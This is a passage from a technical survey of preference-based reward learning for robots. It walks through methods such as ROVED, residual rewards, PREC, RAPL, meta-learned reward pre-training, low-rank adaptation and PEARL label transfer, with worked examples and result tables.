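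The lower limit changes during training. If it is 2, a label with P = 0.3 has a disagreement of 1.2 and stays as it is. A label with P = 0.05 has a disagreement of 3.0 and may go to the teacher. At P = 0.0005 the disagreement is 7.6, so ROVED reverses the label without asking the teacher. In each round, ROVED sorts 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 to the teacher.

The teacher's answers also train a few small layers on top of the embedding model. These layers also learn to predict what action the robot took between two successive images, which makes the features more sensitive to the robot's movements.

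On most of eight simulated Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many answers from a scripted teacher, and on opening a drawer it needed 80% fewer. SURF did worse than ROVED with the same number of answers. ROVED still needs 250 answers before it begins sorting, and the total budgets run into the thousands. At seven seconds per answer, every thousand would take a person nearly two hours.

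A reversal is risky early in training, when the reward model has learned from few answers. If it is confidently wrong, ROVED replaces a correct label from the judge with an incorrect one. Mistakes that the judge and the reward model share also remain uncorrected, because no disagreement triggers a question to the teacher. Both might score a gripper hovering beside the door handle too highly, since the image resembles one of a door being opened. A simple safeguard would be to show the teacher a small random sample of the kept and reversed labels, in addition to the doubtful ones.

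When Ghosh and colleagues trained the embedding model without the teacher's answers, or without action prediction, success first rose and then fell, a typical symptom of bad automatic labels. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those the teacher had judged, and the automatic labels there were less accurate. On a real robot, a learned reward that keeps rising while behaviour gets worse is therefore a reason to suspect the labels.

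### Correcting a rough reward

A designer often knows part of what a good reward should contain, such as that the hand should approach the button. *Residual Reward Models* describes a way to keep this knowledge and use preferences to correct it. The total reward is

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀),

where s is the situation and a the robot's action. The rough reward r₀, called the prior, stays fixed. The correction r′ is a neural network with an output between −1 and 1, and it receives the prior's value as one of its inputs. Training puts the sum of the two into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts only the correction.

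Suppose a person prefers segment A to segment B, but the prior gives A 0.2 points per step and B 0.6. A correction of +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B changes these to 0.5 and 0.3, which puts A ahead. The correction can add or subtract at most 1 point per step, so it can change the gap by at most 2. If the prior had put B ahead by 3, no number of labels could have fixed the ranking. The method scales down priors with large values to make this less likely.

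In simulation, the method learned to press a button with 100% success even when the prior was a sensible reward with its sign reversed. Policies trained on priors alone reached at most 60% across the two tasks in this test. A reward model learned from demonstrations got stuck at 20% success on the button task when it was trained further on preferences, but it reached 100% when it was kept fixed as the prior and combined with a learned correction.

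With a reasonable prior, the robot moves towards the goal early on, so the first clips are worth comparing. When the scripted teacher gave 5 labels per round instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while success with the corrected hand-written and language-model priors stayed at 85% or more. The prior also limits the damage from wrong answers. With 10% of answers wrong, the robot pressed the button in 16.0% of trials using an existing preference method and 98.8% using a corrected hand-written prior. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 2.3% and 46.0%.

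Five volunteers also gave 400 labels for a simulated window-opening task, and the robot learned faster and succeeded more often with a prior than with PEBBLE. But the volunteers saw each clip's total reward on screen as a "soft reference", so their labels were not independent of the reward they were meant to replace.

The policies tested on a real Franka arm were trained in simulation, where a program used the simulator's true reward to give 50 labels every 5,000 steps. After 800,000 steps, the method with a prior picked up a block and took it to a target in 95% of real trials, while PEBBLE succeeded in none. The success rates were closer for pushing a block, at 95% for the method with a prior and 90% for PEBBLE. Because the labels came from a program, this tested faster training rather than learning from people on a real robot.

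A prior that looks plausible can still reward the wrong behaviour. For a two-legged walker, a language model wrote a prior that gave up to one point for speed and up to one for posture and height combined. A walker that stood still at the right height could earn half the maximum, compared with a sixth under the benchmark's own reward. Before training, a designer can check a prior by using it alone to pick the winner of each pair that a person has labelled. A prior that matches the person's choices on 45 of 50 pairs is useful. One that matches on 25 is no better than guessing, and one that matches on only 5 is probably reversed.

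### Pooling answers from many users

Thirty people who use the same kind of robot may each be willing to label only a few clips. Training a separate reward for each person leaves very little data per reward, while pooling everyone's answers mixes people who want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each group. It is intended for products such as powered exoskeletons, where a manufacturer would have to validate every policy it ships.

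In PREC, users rate single segments as good or bad instead of comparing segments. A neural network first learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This training uses no labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. The network's learned features then feed a small reward model for each group, and the algorithm alternates between two steps.

The first step assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels. Suppose a user has labelled three segments, and the first group's reward model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The second group's model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.072. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.072), or about 88%. The second step trains each reward model on all the labels,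 with a weight of 1 for labels from its own group and 0.05 for the rest. The small weight keeps the model for a group of two or three users from fitting their mistakes too closely.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, differently and gave 50 or 100 labels. With three or five groups, users were more satisfied on average than with one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The worst-off 30% also did better. These advantages largely remained when random errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

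Thirty users giving 50 labels each provide 1,500 labels, or about 500 for each of three reward models. The method reduces the work per person, but it needs enough people with similar preferences. The simulated users all judged by the same three qualities, which real people may not do.

A few wrong labels can put a user in the wrong group. The user then gets a robot trained for other people, and their remaining labels distort that group's reward model. Average satisfaction can hide this harm. On the two-legged walker, removing both the label-free features and the small weight for non-members lowered average satisfaction from 0.58 to 0.48, but lowered the satisfaction of the worst-off 30% from 0.48 to 0.19. To find misplaced users, a manufacturer could set aside a few labels from each person and check whether their group's reward model predicts them.

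### Teaching the robot which differences matter

A reward model that works from camera images has to learn both which parts of the image matter and how to score them from the same few labels. RAPL, the method introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses the labels only to learn which parts matter and takes the score from demonstrations.

The method starts with a pretrained vision model φ, which converts each image into a list of features. A video of T frames becomes a set of T feature lists, each with weight 1/T. The distance d between two videos is the lowest total cost of matching their sets by optimal transport, where the cost c of matching two frames is the difference between their features.

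A person now ranks three videos, i above j above k. The best one, i, serves as a reference point. If the features capture what the person cares about, j should be closer to i than k is. RAPL puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative distances in place of total rewards:

P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))).

The loss is −ln P, as for ordinary comparisons, so it is high when j is farther from i than k is. Training changes the vision model's features to bring j closer to i and push k away. Two videos should end up close together if they differ only in the colour of the table, and far apart if they differ in how the robot grips a cup.

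Once the features are trained, the reward follows from the same distance. RAPL matches the robot's video to a demonstration that the person likes. If μ(t, t′) is the weight that the matching moves from the robot's frame t to the demonstration's frame t′, the reward at time t is

r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) × μ(t, t′),

where the sum runs over all the frames t′ of the demonstration. Adding up these rewards over the robot's whole video gives exactly −d, so a policy that maximises its total reward also minimises its distance from the demonstration. With two frames per video, for example, a robot frame that matches at a cost of 0.2 earns −0.1, because its weight is 0.5. A second frame that matches at a cost of 0.8 earns −0.4, and the total is −0.5.

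The reward therefore needs preferred demonstrations as well as rankings. In simulation, Tian and colleagues supplied ten demonstrations and matched each attempt to the closest one. If all ten show the task done the same way, an attempt that does it differently can earn a low reward, even if the person would like it equally well.

In the main test, a simulated Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. A program ranked the videos. With 150 rankings, the robot succeeded in about 70% of trials, roughly the same as with the true reward. In the later study, Tian and colleagues also report success rates of about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings reached about 10% at most, and doubling the rankings to 300 improved it only slightly.

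The ordinary reward model had no demonstrations to match, so the comparison favours RAPL. But demonstrations alone don't explain the difference, because rewards that matched the same kind of demonstrations using other pretrained features also reached about 10% at most. One of these feature sets came from temporal cycle-consistency, which trains a vision model to line up the stages of a task across videos.

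### When the features are wrong

A reward based on poor features can be high for behaviour that the person dislikes. In a simpler simulation, the person wanted the robot to push an object to a goal while keeping out of a marked zone. A reward based on temporal cycle-consistency rose as the object approached the goal, even when the robot went straight through the zone, because the features captured progress towards the goal but not whether the robot avoided the zone.

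Researchers can look for such problems before training a policy by plotting which frames match between videos. Tian and colleagues did this for an expert video paired with one good and one bad video. With RAPL's features, the good video lined up with the expert's frame by frame, while the bad video's frames matched all the expert's frames about equally. With other features, both plots were blurred. Someone with a few videos they have already judged can repeat this check in minutes.

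Heat maps of the parts of the image that most affected the features showed a similar problem. The ordinary reward model responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's features depended more on the objects and the goal.

This lower dependence on the arm also helps when the robot changes. Tian and colleagues trained the features on videos of the Franka arm and then used the reward, without new rankings, to train a simulated Kuka arm on the same task. The Kuka arm did about as well as it did with the true reward, while it rarely succeeded with the other learned rewards. The rank correlation between learned and true reward over the course of a video, where 1 is perfect agreement, still fell from 0.59 on the Franka arm to 0.47 on the Kuka, and from 0.38 to 0.31 for the ordinary reward model. Both arms did the same task in the same scene, so the result is little evidence about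 robots that would have to use a different technique.

### Twenty rankings on a real robot

For the hardware tests, Tian and colleagues began with policies that could already pick up a cup, pick up a bag of chips and put a fork in a bowl, each trained on 100 demonstrations. The policies often did this in ways the user disliked, such as touching the inside of the cup or crushing the chips. The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial ones, which were then used to train the policy directly. The user judged the result in 15 different arrangements of each task. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

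| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL's average equals that of the 100 human rankings. The claim of five times less human data is based on this result and doesn't count the demonstrations. With 15 trials per task, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between methods mean little. The improvement over the original policy is clearer, especially for the cup.

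The 200 artificial rankings are pseudo-labels, and any error in the features affects all of them. On the fork task, for example, the ordinary reward model's artificial rankings left the robot no better than before. The user can see this by watching only a few trials, so it makes sense to spot-check some artificial rankings first and to compare the adjusted policy with the original before using it.

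## Pre-training a reward model on earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh pre-train the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, so that a person's answers about a new task only have to adjust it. For example, a laboratory that has taught a robot arm to open windows and drawers already has data on how the hand should approach a handle and move it. A reward model trained from scratch on door opening would have to learn this again from new labels.

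A program can make the earlier comparisons instead of people. Hejna and Sadigh used a scripted teacher, which is possible if the old recordings include rewards. If only the trained policies remain, then for each task a program can label the behaviour of the policy trained for it as preferred over the behaviour of policies trained for other tasks.

### Weights that adapt in a few steps

The pre-training uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general technique from 2017. MAML searches for starting weights that need only a small adjustment to fit any one of the earlier tasks.

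Write ψ for the starting weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from earlier task i, and L for the Bradley–Terry loss. The inner step adapts the weights to one task:

ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ).

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer step changes the starting weights to reduce the loss that remains after the inner steps:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ),

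where β is a second step size, the sum runs over the earlier tasks, and the gradient is taken with respect to ψ. In practice, each outer step uses four tasks. It adapts to 32 comparisons from each and measures the remaining loss on another 32. On a new task only the inner step is needed, starting from ψ and using the person's labels.

Suppose the reward has a single weight w and equals w × x, where x is how far open a drawer is. Over the first segment x adds up to 3, and over the second it adds up to 1, so the totals are 3w and w. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first segment a probability of P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2w)). If w starts at 0.5, P is 0.73. A person who wants the drawer open prefers the first segment, so the loss is 0.31 and its gradient is −2(1 − P), or −0.54. With α = 0.5, one inner step gives

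w = 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.54) = 0.77.

P rises to 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.19.

For the outer step, suppose the earlier tasks were opening and closing this drawer, with opposite labels on the same pair. If w starts at 1, the loss after one inner step is 0.10 for opening and 0.82 for closing, or 0.92 in total. If w starts at 0, the inner step moves it to 0.5 for opening and −0.5 for closing, and the loss is 0.31 for each, or 0.63 in total. The outer step therefore moves a starting weight of 1 towards 0, from which the model can adapt equally well to either task.

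A neural network also has to learn what to measure. If it were trained on the pooled labels with no task identifiers, the opening and closing labels would cancel out, and it could learn to ignore the drawer. MAML favours a network that detects the drawer's position, because a single gradient step can then turn that position into either a reward or a penalty.

### Starting again after each round

The robot asks questions during training, often eight at a time. After each round, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapt it again to all the labels collected so far, taking at most 40 inner steps. If the model still fits fewer than 95% of the labels, they continue from there with ordinary training.

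The reward model is reset to its pre-trained weights each round because the best-fitting reward changes as labels arrive. Early clips show clumsy attempts, and later ones show near successes. Without a reset, the model would have trained on the first eight labels three times by the end of the third round, but on the newest eight only once. MAML also prepares only the pre-trained weights for fast adaptation, and continued training moves the model away from them.

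A comparison method called Init loads the same pre-trained weights once and then updates them in the ordinary way, as PEBBLE does. On the Meta-World tasks, it generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. Pre-trained weights therefore help by themselves, and the way the full method re-adapts them helps further. Init differs from the full method in both the reset and the type of update, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters more. It also doesn't show that MAML is better than ordinary pre-training, because Init starts from MAML's weights too.

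### Results with scripted labels

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks, using 1.5 million scripted labels, and tested on six others with five random seeds per method. They set the number of new labels for each test task at a twentieth of the largest budget in the PEBBLE experiments:

| New task | Scripted labels |
|---|---|
| Closing a window, closing a door | 200 each |
| Unlocking a door, pressing a button | 500 each |
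| Opening a drawer | 1,000 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 2,500 |

The pre-trained method reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks. On every task except pressing the button, it eventually matched a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of labels. With 20 times as many labels, it did about as well as the pre-trained method.

The factor of 20 was chosen before the experiment, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller. With half the labels, the pre-trained method did nearly as well at closing the window, unlocking the door and sweeping. PEBBLE was tested only with its full budget and with a twentieth of it, so we don't know how it would have done with, say, a quarter. The 2,500 labels for sweeping would still take a person almost five hours at seven seconds each.

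In another test, a simulated two-legged robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds. With only about 100 labels, the pre-trained method performed far better than PEBBLE did with 1,000. Init did almost as well as the full method, perhaps because the reset matters less when the tasks differ only in one number.

On the same running task, Hejna and Sadigh also tried a method that learns from examples of success. Given 200 snapshots from an expert robot, it learned more slowly than the pre-trained method did from 200 comparisons and ended with a lower score. Collecting such snapshots also requires a robot that can already do the task.

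### Tests with people and on a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh then had people answer the questions instead of a program, though the pre-training labels were still scripted. By answering 64 questions, an expert user taught a simulated arm to close a window, a task on which PEBBLE failed completely with the same number of questions. On the simpler reaching task, all four users got better results with the pre-trained method than with PEBBLE.

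Pre-training also made the Meta-World questions easier to answer, because the robot began to handle objects earlier. Midway through the door-closing task, one question from the pre-trained method compared a closed door with an open one, while PEBBLE's clips showed a door that was at best partly closed. The user skipped fewer questions with the pre-trained method and agreed with the true reward more often. Each method had only two runs per task, so these results are much weaker evidence than the scripted ones.

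In the hardware tests, a Franka arm had to move its hand, or push a block, to a goal it had not seen in pre-training. Only the learned reward indicated where the goal was. The policies trained in simulation, using 200 scripted labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, and then ran on the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal.

| Task | Pre-trained reward model | PEBBLE |
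|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pre-training helped in all four cases, but none of the averages meets Hejna and Sadigh's definition of success, which is ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The first pushing result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 cm. Both methods did better on the second pushing goal, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

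### When earlier tasks mislead

The method assumes that the old and new tasks describe the robot's situation and actions with the same variables, so a reward model can't be reused directly on an arm with a different number of joints. The reward and, to some extent, the way objects move can differ between tasks.

The new task also has to resemble the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better on a task very unlike those in the pre-training data. One could check this by setting aside a few labels after the first rounds and testing whether the adapted model predicts them much better than a model trained from scratch.

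Pre-training can hinder learning even when a new task looks familiar. When the expert user taught the robot to close a door, PEBBLE made real progress, although it had failed on the window, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. The pre-trained reward model favoured grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required, which is harder to learn. Hejna and Sadigh think pre-training restricted the new reward too much in this case. The benchmark counts a slammed door as a success, but a person at home might well prefer the robot to use the handle.

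The method also needs a lot of data from the earlier tasks. In a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, it did poorly with three earlier tasks and only 100 labels for each, even with another 100 labels from the new task.

### Adapting without forgetting

Hejna and Sadigh's robot doesn't need to retain the old tasks, but a person may want a robot to keep doing its present task in a different way, such as closing a drawer from the right. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights of the old reward model, can then erase what the model had learned. After 200 scripted labels that favoured approaching from the right, the model gave high scores to only a narrow range of behaviour. A robot that followed it would avoid the left side but might push against the table and leave the drawer open.

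Their remedy is low-rank adaptation, which keeps the old weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have only 8,192. B starts with zeros, so the first scores are exactly those of the old model.

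On a simulated button task with 200 labels, the robot scored 1,044 on the original task with low-rank adaptation and 210 with ordinary fine-tuning. With 400 labels, the scores were 1,825 and 1,290. But preserving the old task can make the robot satisfy the new preference less well. On the drawer task with 200 labels, low-rank adaptation scored −94 on the new preference and fine-tuning scored −18, where higher is better.

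Marta and colleagues also adapted a four-legged Spot robot that follows a person, so that it would stay on one side of them. They ran each method 20 times:

| Method | Followed successfully | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation | 65% | 10% |
| SURF | 75% | 40% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 20% |

A program generated the labels, but Marta and colleagues saw no difference when they answered the questions themselves. The old reward model had been trained on a single task, without meta-learning to prepare it to adapt, so the failure of fine-tuning here isn't evidence against MAML.

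### Adapting only a few numbers

Another way to avoid overfitting a small set of labels is to learn general features first and use the labels only to weight them. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, apply this to preferences that depend on the situation. For example, a person may want a robot to carry a cup well away from a laptop only when the cup is full. The robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. A small network learns from the answers how much that distance matters for a given cup. New tasks can then reuse the feature, adjusted for the situation, and a few comparisons determine its weight in the reward.

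With simulated users and 5 to 10 comparisons per new reward, this method predicted which of two situations a user would prefer up to 15% better than models pre-trained on up to 50 tasks. It doesn't need earlier tasks, but somebody has to name the relevant features beforehand. In a separate study, 12 people taught the robot their own preferences this way. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly separates shared features from personal weights, and fits a reward to a new user from a few dozen ranked pairs.

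The features can also come from recordings with no rewards or labels at all. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first train a network on such recordings to predict which situations the robot will reach later. The network converts each segment into a list of features, b. It also trains a policy that takes a list of numbers, z, as a description of the task. The preference labels then only have to determine z, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

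P = exp(z · b₁) / (exp(z · b₁) + exp(z · b₂)),

where z · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. While the features stay fixed, finding z is a simple problem with a few hundred unknowns. The policy for that z already exists, so the robot can act on it immediately.

With 2,000 scripted labels, this search alone gave an average score of 663 on four tasks for a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best other offline preference method. Fine-tuning the features on the same labels raised the score to 847. In a related test, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. The advantage was much smaller on a Meta-World button task with labels from people, where the success rate was 71.2%, compared with 70.0% for a method that builds ranked lists. The method needs recordings that cover the new task. When a simulated dot had to reach a corner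 that the recordings rarely visited, the method scored 6, compared with 927 for another corner.

### Whether meta-learning is still the method of choice

Recent robot work mostly adapts general-purpose pre-trained models by ordinary or low-rank fine-tuning, without MAML. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) adapted an embedding model while teaching a simulated arm to close a door, then reused it for closing a drawer. They did the same for closing and then opening a window. In both cases, the method needed only 500 labels on the second task to match PEBBLE with 2,000. Even without an earlier task, it matched PEBBLE's 2,000-label performance using 1,000 labels, so reuse itself roughly halved the number of labels.

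Researchers now often start from a large vision-language model instead of a collection of earlier robot tasks. Torne and colleagues use one with about 4 billion weights, freeze the part that processes images and train the rest on their preference labels. *CLIFT* (2026) uses 100 comparisons from one expert to calibrate a single reward model for all of its humanoid robot's tasks, because a good grasp or smooth movement is useful in many of them. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) uses low-rank adaptation to fine-tune *Robometer* (2026), a reward model meant for many robots, on comparisons that a program builds from failed, reversed and mismatched recordings.

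Tests on policies also favour ordinary pre-training over meta-learning. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that when new tasks were not just variations of old ones, multi-task training followed by fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning, and was simpler and needed less computation. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) reached a similar result for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues relied on such evidence when they compared their method with multi-task training rather than with meta-learning. However, a reward model may behave differently from a policy, and Hejna and Sadigh did not test MAML against ordinary pre-training on the same comparisons.

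Researchers still use MAML for the reward models of language models, where they have many small, similar sets of labels. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each user as a task, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) does the same with languages. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give the model a few comparisons in its input instead of changing its weights. They show that a standard network then retains a systematic error, but adapts if it also receives the time each person took to answer. Robot labelling software could record that time without asking people anything more.

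## Transferring labels to a task that has none

A pre-trained reward model needs some preference labels for a new task before it can adapt. Zero-shot transfer tries to avoid this requirement. It uses preference labels from a source task and unlabelled recordings of a target task to identify which target behaviours correspond to the source behaviours that people preferred.

Ordinary optimal transport, which VOTP uses to match clips of a single task, needs a cost for matching each item in one set to each item in the other. When the sets come from different tasks, that cost may be meaningless, because an entry in one recording might be the position of a door handle while the same entry in the other is the position of a tap.

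### Matching by distances within each task

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first zero-shot method for transferring preference labels. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport that compares distances within one task to distances within the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two robots that have three states each. If both sets of states lie along a line, they have the same internal geometry, even if their raw numbers have nothing in common.

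Write xᵢ for the source segments and yⱼ for the target segments, with dₛ and dₜ for the distances within each task. Tᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. PEARL looks for the matching T that minimises

Σ (dₛ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − dₜ(yⱼ, yⱼ′))² Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′,

where the sum runs over all pairs of source segments and all pairs of target segments. The cost is low if segments that are far apart in the source task match segments that are far apart in the target task.

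The matching then carries the labels over. Let z(xᵢ, xᵢ′) be 1 if the second segment is better and 0 if the first is. The label for two target segments is

z(yⱼ, yⱼ′) = Σ Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′ z(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

summed over all pairs of different source segments. These values are small, so PEARL rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and then rounds each one to 0 or 1.

Suppose the source task is opening a door. Segment x₁ misses the handle, x₂ opens the door, and the person prefers x₂. The distance between them is 4. The target task is opening a drawer, where y₁ misses the handle, y₂ opens the drawer, and the distance is 5. Each segment has a weight of 0.5. If t is the weight that moves from x₁ to y₁, then t also moves from x₂ to y₂, and the rest, 0.5 − t, moves crosswise. The cost works out as

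164 t(0.5 − t) + 2[t² + (0.5 − t)²].

At t = 0.5, the two misses match each other and so do the two successes. The first term is zero, and the cost is 0.5. The label z(y₁, y₂) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, while z(y₂, y₁) is 0. Rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, so y₂, which opens the drawer, is the better segment.

### The reversed matching costs the same

At t = 0, the miss at the door matches the success at the drawer, and the cost is again 0.5:

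| t | Matching | Cost | Drawer segment labelled better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Miss with miss, success with success | 0.5 | The success |
| 0.25 | Every segment split evenly | 10.5 | Neither |
| 0 | Miss with success, success with miss | 0.5 | The miss |

A different distance measure would not help, because two segments have only one distance between them in each task, and it is the same in both directions. The algorithm can use it to determine that the segments differ, but not which one is good.

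Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) found this ambiguity when they used the same distance for imitation in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*. They gave a simulated two-legged walker one recording of a running cheetah, a robot with a different body. The walker learned to run forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Their theory predicts this, because it guarantees the right behaviour only up to transformations that preserve distances, such as reflections.

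With more segments, the distances can indicate which matching is correct. Suppose each task has two successes and two failures. The successes are 1 apart, the failures are 3 apart, and every success is 5 from every failure. The correct matching has a mismatch score of 0 and the reversed one has a score of 1. But if the failures are the closer pair in the target task, perhaps because the robot always fails by hardly moving, the reversed matching has the lower score. The lower-scoring matching is therefore correct only if good and bad behaviour are spread out in similar ways in both tasks.

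PEARL's solver also depends on such differences. It starts by spreading every segment's weight evenly, and its first step matches segments that are far from the rest in one task with those that are far from the rest in the other. In the example with two segments per task, neither segment is farther out than the other, so the solver keeps the even split and the labels remain tied.

### How far PEARL's results answer this worry

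Liu and colleagues used four source segments at a time, which need only six pairwise labels. In Meta-World, two came from an expert policy and two from a random one. The algorithm sorted the target recordings into two clusters by similarity, drew two segments from each cluster, and matched these four to the source segments. It repeated this until it had 100 to 1,000 pseudo-labels, depending on the task.

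The table gives the share of correct pseudo-labels and the success rate of the resulting policies. The last column is for an ordinary reward model trained on the same number of scripted labels from the target task.

| Target task | Correct labels, from button pressing / tap closing | Success with transferred labels, from button pressing / tap closing | Success with scripted target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
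| Opening a window | 87.0% / 87.0% | 88.0% / 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Closing a door | 78.0% / 72.0% | 78.4% / 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Opening a drawer | 76.6% / 77.0% | 84.0% / 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 69.5% / 68.4% | 80.0% / 75.2% | 86.0% |

Two further transfers used Robomimic, a benchmark with recordings of human operators, where 70.0% and 63.2% of the labels were correct. Across all ten transfers, 74.9% of labels were correct on average. The average success rate was 78.1% with transferred labels and 83.8% with scripted target labels.

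PEARL's labels were 75% correct on average, whereas about half would be correct if the direction of each matching were random, so PEARL usually found the right direction. But that average could result from a few errors in every group of four segments, or from three quarters of the groups being right and the rest entirely reversed.

One result looks like the second case. An ordinary reward model trained on labels that PEARL transferred from button pressing to door closing led to an average success rate of 59.6%. The standard deviation was 49.1 points over five runs, so some runs must have succeeded nearly always and others almost never. Reversed labels would produce that split, but unstable policy training could too.

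The accuracy also depended little on the source task. Replacing button pressing with tap closing changed it by at most six points, and using 16 source segments instead of 4 did not change it. The method may therefore rely mostly on a general difference between expert and random behaviour, and on target recordings that fall into two similar groups. One safeguard would be to include one human-labelled target pair in every group, because that pair can show which way round the matching should go.

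### Training on labels that may be wrong

With a quarter of its labels wrong, PEARL needs a reward model that tolerates errors. Its model predicts two numbers for each time step, an average reward r and a spread σ. The loss is

L(r) + λL(r + σε) + α × penalty,

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 0.1 in most of the experiments. Training averages the second term over five draws of the noise. The penalty, with a small weight α, applies when σ gets too small, since training would otherwise shrink the spread to zero. The noise probably helps by making it harder for the model to fit a few odd labels exactly.

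With the same transferred labels, this model raised average success from 71.2% to 78.1%. It also did better than the ordinary model when Liu and colleagues reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of scripted labels, especially at the higher error rates.

However, success rates are weak evidence of whether the labels are correct. On the cube-lifting task, labels that were 63.2% correct led to 74.4% success, compared with 68.8% for scripted labels. Offline training can also do well without a useful reward, and Liu and colleagues did not test a reward of zero at every step. They did test transferring labels by direct similarity between the raw recordings, which reached 38.1% on the Meta-World tasks, compared with 84.0% for PEARL.

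PEARL assumes that both tasks have the same action space, so it does not cover transfer to an arm with different joints. The state variables can differ, as they did in the transfer to cube lifting. PEARL also needs recordings of the target task that include some good behaviour. The Meta-World recordings came from PEBBLE runs that had already used 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels on the target task.

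### Matching comparisons in a learned space

PrefO2O, from October 2026, doesn't need a shared action space and trains the robot with new trials instead of fixed recordings. Wang and colleagues collected 100 labels from people for each source task, and usually used three source tasks. The method first learns from these labels, then moves to the target task.

1. A small input adapter for each task converts every situation and action into a list of numbers of a standard length. Shared layers process these lists and average them over the segment. Each segment ends up as one list, z, of the same length for every robot.
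2. For each labelled pair, the method subtracts one list from the other. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, turns this difference into a preference vector. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, similar averages and spreads across tasks, and vectors from which a small network can predict the label.
3. A reward model learns to score segments from z. It trains jointly with the other parts.
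4. On the target task, the shared layers and the reward model start from what they learned and keep adapting. The autoencoder stays fixed. If the robot's inputs have a new size, the input adapter starts from scratch.
5. As the robot practises, the method uses Gromov–Wasserstein matching to match its new pairs of segments to the labelled source pairs. Each target pair gets the label that has the most weight among its matches.
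6. The reward model trains on these pseudo-labels with a confidence weight for each, and PEBBLE's training loop improves the policy.

The confidence weight is the share of the matched weight that supports the winning label, multiplied by exp(−D/D̄), where D is the error in reconstructing the target pair's difference and D̄ is the average error for source pairs. If 80% of the matched weight supports a label and D equals the source average, the confidence weight is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. If D is twice the average, the confidence weight drops to 0.11. Target pairs unlike any in the source tasks therefore have little influence. The method also starts with only 20% unfamiliar pairs in each batch and raises that share during training.

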